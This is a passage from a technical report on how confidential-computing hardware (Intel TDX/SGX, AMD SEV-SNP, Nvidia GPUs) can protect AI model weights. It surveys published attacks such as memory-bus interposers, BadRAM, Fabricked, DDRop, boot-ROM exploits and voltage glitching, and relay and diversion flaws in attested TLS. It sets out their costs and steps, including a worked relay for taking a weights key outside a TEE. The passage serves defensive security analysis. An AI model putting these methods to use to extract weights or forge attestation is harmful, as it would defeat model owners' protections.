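Reports for SGX and TDX both depend on one Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. It holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which serves as a device identity key. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and the PCK certifies the machine's attestation keys. The team extracted the PCK by observing a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's verification rated UpToDate, its highest status. They could then certify attestation keys they had created themselves and use them to sign any report. According to the Ritual engineer, one of these reports contained nonsensical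 measurements and still verified as UpToDate. Giving the machine a new attestation key would not shut the team out, because they would still hold the PCK.

#### A genuine Nvidia report from another computer

The researchers then tested real systems, including BuilderNet and dstack. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Dstack is a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. Some dstack programs also use Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and require an Nvidia attestation report.

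Chuang and colleagues met this requirement with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did this for two programs, a server for interactive notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation even though their work ran without TEE protection.

The team did this without breaking anything of Nvidia's. They relayed a report signed by a real GPU. Normally, the approved software in the confidential virtual machine prevents this by collecting the evidence from the GPU attached to it. An attacker who can forge the processor's report doesn't need to run the approved software, so the evidence can come from a GPU elsewhere.

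Few of the checks in the policy above would have caught this attack. A fresh random number doesn't help, since the attacker can pass it on to the real GPU and get a fresh report back. The GPU's certificates, revocation status and measurements all pass, because nothing is wrong with the GPU. A list of expected GPUs would stop a thief who borrowed or rented one elsewhere, but not a customer who owns an approved GPU, gets a report from it, and decrypts the weights on another machine in the same room.

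#### Secrets taken without forging anything

The researchers used a different attack on Secret Network, whose validating computers all share one master key, much as every customer of a locked model might receive the same key to the weights. They attached the interposer to a validator and read out a private key that the application's own enclave used for receiving secrets. That gave them the master key without attacking Intel's enclaves or needing the PCK. They could also have obtained the master key by forging a report.

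In the key release procedure, the loader generates a similar private key inside the TEE and uses it to decrypt the service's reply. A host able to read that key could get the weights' key without tampering with the attestation. Whether this would work on a particular loader depends on how its cryptographic code uses memory, and Chuang and colleagues did not test any loaders.

The AMD result is narrower than press summaries suggest, because the researchers did not extract the chip's own attestation key. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server processor. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding did not prevent this because it stops the host's software from seeing encrypted memory but has no effect on a device attached to the memory bus.

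Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, and expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

| | Foreshadow | SGAxe | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | SGX on Intel Core processors | SGX on an Intel Core i9 PC | SGX on Xeon servers with DDR4 | SGX and TDX on Xeon servers with DDR5 |
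| Cause | Processor uses cached data despite a failed check | Data reaches an internal buffer after the clean-up | Deterministic memory encryption | Deterministic memory encryption |
| Access | A program on the same machine; administrator rights help | Control of the operating system | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Cost and time | Software only; often seconds on a vulnerable machine | Software only; seconds to rebuild the sealing key from captured data | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes |
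| Fully patched? | Yes; no patch existed | Yes; rated TRUSTED | Patches do not address the cause | Yes; rated UpToDate |
| Key obtained | Group attestation key | Group attestation key | That machine's attestation key | That machine's certification key (PCK) |
| Repair | Microcode and system software updates | Microcode, announced for June 2020 | None | None |
| What a verifier could notice | Nothing in anonymous mode | In linkable mode, a change of machine | A processor not on its list | A processor not on its list |

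### The vendors' reply

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 paper, where it had already said that the new memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering when an attacker has physical access. Intel therefore planned no CVE, the public identifier that normally marks a product vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations, because AMD's technical description of SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks.

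Both companies published the exclusion before the attacks, and Intel had a reasonable engineering reason for it. A TEE limited to 512 MB could hold only a small fraction of a large model, so the design that resisted bus probes could not have protected weights on this scale.

Companies have often left out or contradicted the exclusion of physical attacks when describing these systems to buyers. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) gives examples. Cloudflare described AMD's memory encryption as protecting data on a stolen server, Anthropic wrote that its enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", and Meta repeated an industry body's claim that TEEs protect against anyone with physical access to the hardware. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the party that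 runs the chip from the party that secures it. Much of that separation is lost if the customer must trust the operator never to open the server.

Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on whom the key holder fears.

The vendors have a good case when the key holder trusts the host. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the usual threat model for TDX and SEV-SNP as an attacker who controls all the host's software but has no physical access to the server. Someone who hacks a large cloud provider fits that description. To use an interposer in a Google data centre, an outsider would have to get past armed guards and biometric checks, attach the device to a running server and leave with the data. The Ritual engineer calls such an attack "loud" because too many people would know about it.

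Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines, argues that removing the host from the set of trusted parties was a bad goal, and that the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customer data. She also argues that no provider would order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistle-blower could destroy the business. This is persuasive for the largest clouds, but less so for a single employee with legitimate access when the work takes 15 minutes.

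If the key holder accepts any genuine Intel machine, a thief with stolen files can attach an interposer to his own server at home, a case the exclusion leaves out. If the key holder also requires a processor on an approved list, or evidence of the machine's location, the thief has to get past the data centre's guards.

The vendors' reply offers almost nothing to a key holder who does not trust the host. The host owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server out of service for an afternoon without explaining why. Its processors and GPUs are on the approved list. A customer that runs Gemini on its own premises may also have much less to lose from exposure than a cloud company whose business depends on confidentiality. The key holder should treat a valid processor report as evidence about the host's software, and rely on contracts, inspections or sealed hardware for the rest.

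A government that can order the host to cooperate can have an interposer fitted in its data centre. It may not need one if it can also give orders to the chip vendor. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep root key material for every processor they sell, and that the United States could demand it through a national security letter, which is a demand for records with a gag order attached. He calls this speculative, and it's doubtful that a demand for records would extend to signing keys. But his suspicion about retained keys has some basis, at least for Intel's older products. According to van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, Intel's EPID scheme involved keeping a copy of the provisioning key built into each processor, but not of the key from which enclaves derive their sealing keys.

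### No published extraction from a data-centre GPU

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an extraction of a device identity key from a data-centre accelerator made by Nvidia or any other company. The closest result is TEE.fail, which used a genuine GPU attestation report from another computer without extracting the GPU's key.

That is weak evidence that the keys are safe. SGX ran on ordinary PCs, and researchers at many universities spent years attacking it, while an H100 is expensive and Nvidia has published little about how its security processors work. Forging a processor report was also easier than attacking the GPU and made such an attack unnecessary. An interposer like the one in TEE.fail does look less promising against the GPU itself, because the H100's memory is in the same package as the processor and there is no memory slot to put an interposer in.

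A GPU's device identity key would be as useful to a thief as a processor's. A host with such a key could run an unmodified confidential virtual machine on an uncompromised Intel or AMD processor and connect it to a fake H100. The virtual machine would accept the device's certificates, agree on encryption keys with it and send it the weights. A key holder who requires valid reports from both chips can therefore lose the weights through whichever chip is easier to break.

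## Genuine reports that describe the wrong machine

An attacker can also mislead a key holder without extracting a key or forging a signature. The attacker can submit a real report from a secure machine in place of one from an insecure machine, or tamper with a genuine chip so that it signs a false report of the software it has loaded. In both cases the signature, certificate chain and revocation checks pass, because they only establish which chip signed.

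### Relayed reports

A report that arrives over a network identifies the chip that signed it but not the computer that sent it. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes a relay attack, in which a compromised endpoint claims properties that belong to a third system the attacker also controls. The random number in the release procedure doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can forward the number to the uncompromised system.

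The defence, called binding, is to include data in the signed report that ties the report to whoever will receive the secret. Processor reports have a field for this. The software in the confidential virtual machine chooses the field's contents, up to 64 bytes on Intel TDX, and the chip's signature covers them.

Suppose a customer runs the approved loader on an approved server, as the licence allows, but wants to get the key for the weights onto an ordinary laptop. The loader puts only the service's random number in the report's field.

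1. The laptop asks the key release service for the key, and the service sends a random number.
2. The laptop forwards the number to the approved server. The loader there gets a report containing the number and returns it.
3. The laptop sends the service this report, along with a public key that it has just generated.
4. The service finds a valid signature, the approved measurements and the right number. It encrypts the weights' key to the laptop's public key, and the customer has the key outside any TEE.

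Suppose the loader fills the field with a hash of the random number and its own public key. The laptop can still fetch the report, but if it sends its own public key, the service computes a different hash and rejects the request. If the laptop alters the field, the signature no longer matches. If it sends the loader's public key, the service accepts, but only the loader can decrypt the reply.

This works only if the approved software puts nothing but its own key in the field. If a program in the same image attests any data a stranger sends it, the laptop can get its own key signed. The key holder should look for such a program when it examines the image.

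### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

Many products bind the report to a network connection instead of encrypting a single reply, using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on secret keys for the session. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, often inside its certificate, so the client can check the server's software before the handshake finishes.

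Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two colleagues tested whether this ties the report to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled the protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. They tried four values that the server could put in the report's free field:

- the random number that every TLS client sends in its opening message
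- a separate random number meant only for attestation
- a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message
- the server's public key

The team tested seven values for binding the report to a connection, four single values and three combinations of them. An attacker could relay the report in all seven cases. The team had defined three strengths of binding: to the secret the two sides first agree on, to the keys for the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt the data. None of the seven values achieved even the weakest. The server sends the report before the data keys exist, so the report cannot refer to them.

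The attack's requirements depend on what the report contains. If it contains only a random number, the attacker forwards the number and needs no stolen secret, as in the laptop example. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. He could get it through a bug in the server's software, or from whoever supplied the key if it was made outside the TEE.

Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, used a hash of the attestation number and the server's public key. In *TLS and TEEs*, its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding. They add that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but concede that its security depends entirely on that assumption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) goes further and classes binding to the server's certificate as robust, unlike binding only a random number. The disagreement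 is about whether to plan for a leaked private key.

The TEE.fail team took signing keys from a cryptographic library running in an AMD confidential virtual machine. A key can also be weak from the start. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some forms of a random-number instruction return poorly random values while signalling success. The paper doesn't claim that the flaw has exposed any particular product. A valid report can show that software supplied a particular public key without giving any assurance about how the software made that key.

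#### The affected products

Besides Cocos AI, Sardar and colleagues list Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Meta originally used the TLS random number alone. It later published a specification with an attestation number and the server's public key, but that specification also fails in the model. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and did not find the relay.

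Sardar's team told the first vendor in October 2025, and the public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, followed in March 2026. The consortium archived its code in July, and a draft internet standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Privasys, another vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake in September. In Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Cocos AI announces a new design with the middle strength of binding. Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in September 2026.

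Two advisories from August 2026 are more worrying for a key holder because they concern the verifier. In one, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report in which the free field was empty or missing. Even a strong binding gives no protection if the verifier accepts a report without one. Anyone running a release service should test that it refuses both a report with an empty field and one with a stranger's key.

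Sardar and colleagues also conclude from severity scores that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, but the scores are poor evidence for this. The flaw they describe scored 7.5 on the standard ten-point scale, while published attacks on the processors scored 5.9 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores, although they yielded keys that can sign any report. In Cocos AI's case, the attack that scored 7.5 also starts with a private key already taken from a TEE.

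### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's team recommends that the two sides complete the handshake before exchanging the report. Both then hold the session's secrets, so the server can put a value derived from them in its report, and the client can compute the same value itself. An attacker in the middle has separate sessions with the client and the uncompromised machine. Those sessions have different secrets, so a report made for one doesn't match the other.

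Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw therefore lies in one way of composing protocols, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and recommends its pattern of attesting each machine first, giving a secret only to those that pass, and building the private connection from that secret. However, an attacker can also relay the delivery of the secret to the machine that passed, unless the secret is encrypted to a key named in the report. Van Lare doesn't explain how the delivery is tied to that machine. His diagnosis is still right, since none of the seven failures involves a fault in a chip.

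The evidence for attesting after the handshake is good but incomplete. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) reports no known attacks on it, but Sardar, who leads that draft, also helped write one of the proposals for the method and so is not its best judge. The proposals are also unfinished drafts. But the argument from separate session secrets is simple, and several people outside the team have reproduced the attacks on the alternative.

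Miladinovic and colleagues note a drawback of attesting after the handshake, when application data starts to flow before the client has checked the server. A key release service can avoid this problem by withholding the weights' key until the evidence passes. It also has a reason to prefer this order, because a key holder who repeats attestation during a long session, as Nvidia's release notes recommend, needs a way to attest after the handshake anyway.

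*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another approach, in which the report includes a hash of the temporary public value that the server generates for one connection. The client recomputes the hash from its own handshake. An attacker with a leaked certificate key then also needs the temporary private value to carry out a relay. The design requires no change to the application, but it may not satisfy Sardar's team, who argue that a binding needs a secret shared by both ends.

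For releasing weights, the most important measure is still the release policy's requirement to encrypt the weights' key to a public key named in the signed report. This protects the reply even if the connection is compromised. Sardar's model covers only connections in which the server provides the evidence. In the release procedure, the loader contacts the service, so the client provides the evidence and his results don't carry over automatically. Binding the report to the session as well is worth doing if the loader authenticates its connections with a long-lived key that someone might have copied.

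### The right software in the wrong place

A connection can reach a machine that is genuine, runs the approved software and holds its own keys, but isn't the one the key holder meant to reach. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura call this a diversion attack in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. They found it possible in Intel's version of attested TLS and in the draft standard that its authors later withdrew, because the attestation evidence did not include an identifier unique to the hardware.

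Diversion matters when the other machine is easier to attack, a point *TEE Anchor* makes about physical access. A thief who diverts a key release to his own server can attack that server with an interposer. Binding doesn't prevent this, because the report comes from the machine that receives the key.

A list of approved chips does prevent this. Participants in the IETF discussion asked how a key holder would learn which identifiers are legitimate. If the host supplies them, the list keeps out other people's machines but not a weak machine the host chose to include. Proofs of location, or a record made by someone other than the host when the servers were installed, would be better.

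### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

A report can be bound to a connection without showing which GPU is attached. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, describes an attempt to establish both the connection and the GPU's identity. CENSUS had early access to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's verification service was supposed to check the two chips together, but compatibility problems prevented this on Google Cloud, so the team combined the evidence by hand.

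Their client first sent a random number to a server program in the confidential virtual machine. The program generated a key pair and a certificate, then put the number and a hash of the certificate in the TDX report. After checking the report, the client opened a connection that had to use the same certificate and requested the GPU's evidence over it. The program generated a second random number, checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in developer mode, and passed on the signed result from Nvidia's attestation service. The client checked that result against its own policy, then uploaded its workload over the same connection.

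This chain is reasonable as long as the processor's report is trustworthy. The report covers the virtual machine's software, the certificate connects that software to the client, and the software collects evidence from the GPU. But the client never challenged the GPU directly. The second random number came from the server, so the client relied on the server program for both the origin and the freshness of the GPU's evidence. The TEE.fail team exploited the same kind of dependence with its borrowed Nvidia report.

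A key release service can link the two reports. The loader derives the random number for the GPU's report from the service's number and the loader's own public key. It then puts that key and a hash of the GPU's report in the free field of the processor's report. The service can recompute both values to check that the reports belong to the same request and recipient, so a host cannot combine a processor report from one request with a GPU report from another.

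The cross-references between the two reports still don't establish that the GPU is plugged into that server. Someone with a stolen processor key could compute the same values and forward the number to a GPU elsewhere. The cross-references stop attackers who cannot forge either report, but stopping other attackers depends on the chip list and on keeping the processor's keys secret.

The CENSUS team also found a bug in the testing of Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel. The service returns a signed token summarising a report, and the team advises clients to check that the token matches the report they submitted. Otherwise, a valid token for a different report would pass.

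### Real chips that sign false measurements

None of these bindings helps if the chip signs a false measurement. Some of the data used to produce a report is stored in ordinary memory, outside the processor. An attacker who changes that data can start his own virtual machine and have the processor attest it as the approved one. His virtual machine generates its own key pair and puts the public key in the report. The binding is correct, so the service sends him the key to the weights.

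#### BadRAM

In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP. Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size and other details, which the server reads at start-up. The researchers changed the stored size so that the module appeared larger than it was. Two addresses then referred to the same memory location, and the host could use the second to bypass the protection on the first. By restoring old encrypted data, the researchers gave a modified virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved one.

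The attacker needs control of the host's software, brief physical access to the memory module, and about $10 of equipment. On some modules the description is unlocked, so software alone can change it. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicated addresses while the server starts.

That repair assumes the memory will not change after the start-up checks. Battering RAM, the interposer attack published in 2025, creates its duplicate addresses while the server is running. According to Keysight, the interposer cost under $50, and the researchers used it to falsify attestation on SEV-SNP after those checks. The attack works only on the older DDR4 memory.

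#### Fabricked

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, demonstrates Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that requires no physical access. The attacker must control the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the motherboard's start-up firmware, whose signature the processor doesn't verify. AMD's documentation classes both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls them.

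AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The start-up firmware sets some of the network's routing rules. A separate security processor, which is AMD's root of trust, sets and locks the rules for ordinary memory. The researchers found that the rules for device traffic took precedence over the memory rules, contrary to the documentation. Malicious firmware could therefore divert data that the security processor was writing to memory.

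They diverted the writes that set up the table recording who may access each page of memory. As a result, the table did not block the hypervisor from the virtual machines' memory. The team could then read and change that memory, forge attestation reports, and run a victim's virtual machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it.

A key holder can lose weights to this attack in two ways. The host can use a virtual machine with a false measurement to get the key, or it can wait until the approved virtual machine has the weights and then read them out.

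The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025 and proposed two mitigations. AMD acknowledged it, and it is now listed as CVE-2025-54510 with a severity score of 5.9. AMD writes and signs the security processor's firmware, which is supposed to check the routing before it starts SEV-SNP, so a firmware update should be able to fix the flaw. The team also wanted to study Intel's processors but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. TDX has no published equivalent of Fabricked, but that is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot examine Intel's check.

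#### DDRop

DDRop, published in September 2026 by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, is the first interposer attack that actively interferes with DDR5 memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the interposer costs under $200 to build. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs only a short time at the machine to fit the interposer.

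The interposer makes the memory discard selected writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. The old encrypted data stays in place and still decrypts correctly when the processor reads it, because the encryption cannot check whether data is the latest version. This weakness affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and the server version of Intel SGX.

On an up-to-date TDX machine, the team dropped the writes that clear a new page table, the structure that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Data the attacker had left there then acted as the table and let the attacker's virtual machine reach memory belonging to others. The researchers read a victim's memory, switched a victim into debug mode and then restored the original data to hide the change. They also overwrote the launch measurement, so that a virtual machine the attacker controlled could pass as an approved one.

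The researchers demonstrated the memory reading and the debug mode only in TDX's default integrity mode. Overwriting the measurement apparently doesn't depend on that mode, so turning on Intel's optional integrity protection is sensible but not a complete fix. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects on AMD are more limited, that a simple software patch isn't feasible, and that both companies place the attack outside their threat models. The researchers have released the board design and the attack code, so other attackers won't have to design their own.

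| | BadRAM | Fabricked | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent |
| Cause | Server accepts a false description of its memory | Device routing rules override memory rules | Memory encryption cannot detect old data |
| Access | Control of host software and brief physical access; software alone with some modules | Control of hypervisor and start-up firmware | Control of host software and brief physical access |
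| Equipment | About $10 | None | Under $200 |
| Result | False launch measurement | Forged reports; access to protected memory | False launch measurement and access to protected memory, on TDX |
| Repair | AMD firmware that checks memory at start-up | CVE issued; repairable in AMD firmware | No simple software patch |
| What a verifier could notice | Firmware older than the repair | Firmware older than the repair | A processor not on its list |

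For BadRAM and Fabricked, the key holder should find the first fixed firmware version for each processor model in AMD's advisories and refuse anything older, rather than trust the host's word that it has installed the update. The version is hard to fake because AMD derives a chip's attestation key from both the chip's secrets and its firmware version.

Requiring a minimum version does not stop DDRop, because a fully updated server is still vulnerable. The attack's forged report has the expected processor identifier, an approved measurement and a correct binding. As with the earlier interposer attacks, a list of approved chips keeps out a thief but not a host who owns a listed server.

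## Flaws in boot code that cannot be patched

Requiring a minimum firmware version works against BadRAM and Fabricked because AMD can release corrected firmware. A boot ROM's instructions are part of the silicon, so no vendor can correct a mistake in them after the chip is made. For this reason, Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification for chip identities, counts boot ROM code as hardware.

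Every later signature check depends on the boot ROM. An attacker who takes control of it can load firmware that skips the remaining checks, and so does not need to forge the vendor's signature.

Some manufacturers include a way to patch the ROM, which can itself be a risk. The server maker Oxide (2021) found undocumented ROM-patching hardware in an NXP microcontroller. NXP had left it open to unprivileged programs, so an attacker could use it to change code that other software trusted.

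### Fusée Gelée (2018)

The boot ROM of the Tegra X1, an Nvidia processor used in small devices such as the Nintendo Switch, has a recovery mode for loading software over USB when the device can't start normally. This mode is supposed to accept only signed commands. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, showed that the code for routine USB requests let the connected computer make the chip copy up to 65,535 bytes into a much smaller space in memory. The excess overwrote the chip's record of what to run next, so the attacker's program started before the ROM had checked any signature.

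The attacker needs the device itself, a computer and a USB cable. At the end of a normal start-up, the ROM blocks access to the fuses that hold the chip's secrets. Fusée Gelée runs the attacker's program before that point, so the program can read those secrets.

Temkin had planned to publish in June 2018, or earlier if another group released an equivalent attack, but The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported on her working code on 23 April. Nvidia replied the next day with its *Security Notice* (2018), which stressed that the attack needs physical access and said that the Tegra X2, later Tegra chips and Nvidia's GPUs were unaffected. The Tegra has fuses for small ROM patches, but Temkin explained that manufacturers lose access to them when they lock a device for sale. She proposed no remedy for devices already sold. Cisco (2018) issued an update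 that permanently disables the recovery mode on its products that use the chip.

Nvidia's assurance about the Tegra X2 covered only this flaw. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, presented at a hacker conference in 2025, Katze described a different unpatchable flaw in the recovery mode of every Tegra X2. Tesla used the chip in two versions of its Autopilot computer. Katze first had to extract the boot ROM's code by disturbing the chip while it ran. Keeping the code secret had only delayed the flaw's discovery.

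### checkm8 (2019) and Apple's separate security processor

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The attack exploited a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Apple could not fix the bug in phones already sold, and SentinelOne, a security company, noted that the A12 and later chips did not have it.

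Schneier, in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, quotes an interview with axi0mX about the exploit's limits. The attacker must have the phone and must repeat the attack each time the phone starts. The attack also does not get past the Secure Enclave, a security processor that Apple isolates from the main one. An attacker can therefore run any software on the main processor but cannot read the secrets that the Secure Enclave keeps.

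Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (June 2026) describes a boot ROM attack on Apple's A12 and A13 chips. It exploits a hardware bug in the USB controller and a memory protection that the ROM leaves off. Apple's A14 and later chips turn that protection on. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the researchers told Apple before publishing. They did not break into the Secure Enclave, but they warn that control of the boot ROM gives an attacker more ways to try. Sims's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* notes that checkm8 later provided a way around the security chips in some Macs, which gives the warning some precedent.

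### The voltage attack on AMD's secure processor (2021)

AMD's security processor manages the encryption of virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. Its boot ROM loads an AMD public key from a memory chip on the motherboard, checks the key's hash against a stored value, and then uses the key to verify the firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren et al. (2021) briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during the hash comparison. When the timing was right, the processor accepted a key the researchers had created, along with any firmware they signed with it.

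This attack did not require a mistake in the ROM code, so a perfect code review would not have prevented it. It worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors, which were all the generations that supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines at the time. The parts for the attack cost about $42. About one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded, but the equipment retried automatically and succeeded in 14 to 47 minutes on average. Preparing a Zen 3 system took the team less than four hours. AMD acknowledged the findings and declined to make an official statement.

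In one of two attacks, the team used its control of the security processor to install altered firmware that ignores a virtual machine owner's ban on debugging, so that the host can decrypt the machine's memory. The altered firmware does not change the virtual machine's own measurement, so the machine's attestation report still passes. However, the attacker must prepare the particular server that will run the victim's machine.

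The researchers also extracted the secrets from which the processor derives its attestation keys. As proof, they published signatures over their paper's title, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys. A thief can extract these secrets at home from any processor of an affected generation, then sign false reports without physical access to the target. For a key holder this is far worse than altered firmware, because altered firmware exposes only the weights sent to that chip, while a thief with a stolen attestation key can request weights from anywhere.

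In the AMD work, the researchers could not read the key that protects AMD's encrypted firmware, because a separate cryptographic unit in the chip stores it. They could still make that unit use the key, which let them decrypt the firmware they wanted to study.

| | Fusée Gelée | checkm8 | AMD voltage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia Tegra X1 and earlier | Apple A5 to A11 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 server processors |
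| Cause | Unchecked copy length in USB recovery mode | Use of memory after its release | Voltage drop while the ROM checks a key |
| Access and cost | The device, a computer and a USB cable | The device, again at every start | Inside of the server; about $42 |
| Runs unapproved code? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposes the chip's secrets? | Yes, those in the fuses | Not those in the Secure Enclave | Yes, including attestation keys |
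| Repair | New chips; Cisco disabled the mode | New chips | None announced |
| What a verifier could notice | An affected chip model | An affected chip model | An affected processor generation |

### Layered identity

Chip designers have a method for limiting the damage when firmware leaks its secrets. The best-known version is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Each boot stage gets its own secret, computed from the previous stage's secret and a measurement of the new stage's code. If S₀ is the device secret in the fuses, M₁ and M₂ are the measurements of the first two pieces of firmware, and H is a one-way function such as a cryptographic hash, then:

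- S₁ = H(S₀, M₁)
- S₂ = H(S₁, M₂)

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the boot ROM reads S₀ from the fuses. Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* explains that the hardware then hides S₀ from all later code, and that each stage erases its own secret before handing over control. Each stage can also derive a signing key from its secret and have the previous stage certify that key.

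This protects the key holder in two ways. If someone alters the first firmware, M₁ changes, and so do S₁ and every key derived from it, so the altered chip cannot sign with the approved version's key. The vendor can also recover from a leak. If a bug in the second stage exposes S₂, the thief can't work backwards to S₁, because H is one-way. When the vendor fixes the second stage, M₂ changes and the chip computes a new S₂ that the thief doesn't have. The thief can still impersonate the old version, so the key holder has to refuse it.

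A boot ROM flaw that exposes S₀ defeats all of this. Measurements of approved firmware are public, so an attacker who has S₀ can calculate S₁, S₂ and the signing keys for any approved version. An update doesn't shut him out, because he can repeat the calculation as soon as the vendor publishes the new measurements. An attacker who controls the boot ROM could get S₁ even if the chip kept S₀ in a unit that computes with it but never reveals it, like the one that guards AMD's firmware key. He could have the unit compute S₁ from the approved measurement, though he would need to go back to the chip for each new firmware version. That is only a small obstacle for a host that owns the chip.

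AMD's SEV-SNP does something similar with version numbers instead of measurements. For each firmware component, the security processor starts from a secret and hashes it 255 minus *v* times, where *v* is the version number, so version 10 takes 245 hashes and version 9 takes 246. Anyone with the secret for version 10 can hash it once more to get the one for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to reach version 11. Buhren and Krachenfels obtained the secrets for the highest possible version, which let them calculate a Zen 3 processor's attestation key for every combination of versions. Refusing old AMD firmware therefore does not stop someone who has broken the boot ROM of a Zen 3 chip, because they can sign as whatever version the key holder requires.

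### What a similar flaw would mean for a GPU

The H100 also derives its attestation key from a secret stored in the chip's fuses and from firmware measurements. An attacker who could read that secret through a boot ROM flaw could produce the key for approved firmware while the GPU ran different firmware. Altered firmware might also copy the unencrypted weights out of the GPU's memory after a normal release of the decryption key.

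Whether the attacker could also read the device identity key depends on how well Nvidia has separated the H100's control processors. If only the Secure Processor can read that key, as Nvidia's patents indicate, a flaw in the ROM of the Foundation Security Processor might resemble checkm8, letting the attacker run unapproved code but not read the identity key. A flaw in the Secure Processor's ROM would be closer to the AMD case. Gu and colleagues see no security difference in which of the two produces the attestation report. That is reasonable while both processors work as designed, but the choice matters a great deal if one of them has a boot ROM flaw.

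Blackwell may have less separation. Nvidia's driver code indicates that the Secure Processor can start the GPU System Processor on that generation, and Gu and colleagues interpret this as a move to gather early start-up tasks in the Secure Processor. If the Secure Processor also holds the identity key, one flaw could give an attacker control of those tasks and access to the key. A key holder with enough commercial influence should ask Nvidia which processor can read the key, and when during start-up the others lose access to it.

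Boards with the external Microchip security chip check the first firmware twice. This could stop an attacker who tricks the GPU's ROM into accepting a false image, as in the AMD attack. It would not help against a flaw like Fusée Gelée, which the attacker triggers before the ROM checks any image. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an Nvidia patent for a circuit that detects sudden voltage changes. They consider the approach promising but warn that it could miss some changes. The patent doesn't show that Nvidia has put the circuit in a product.

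### A published flaw in Nvidia's firmware checks

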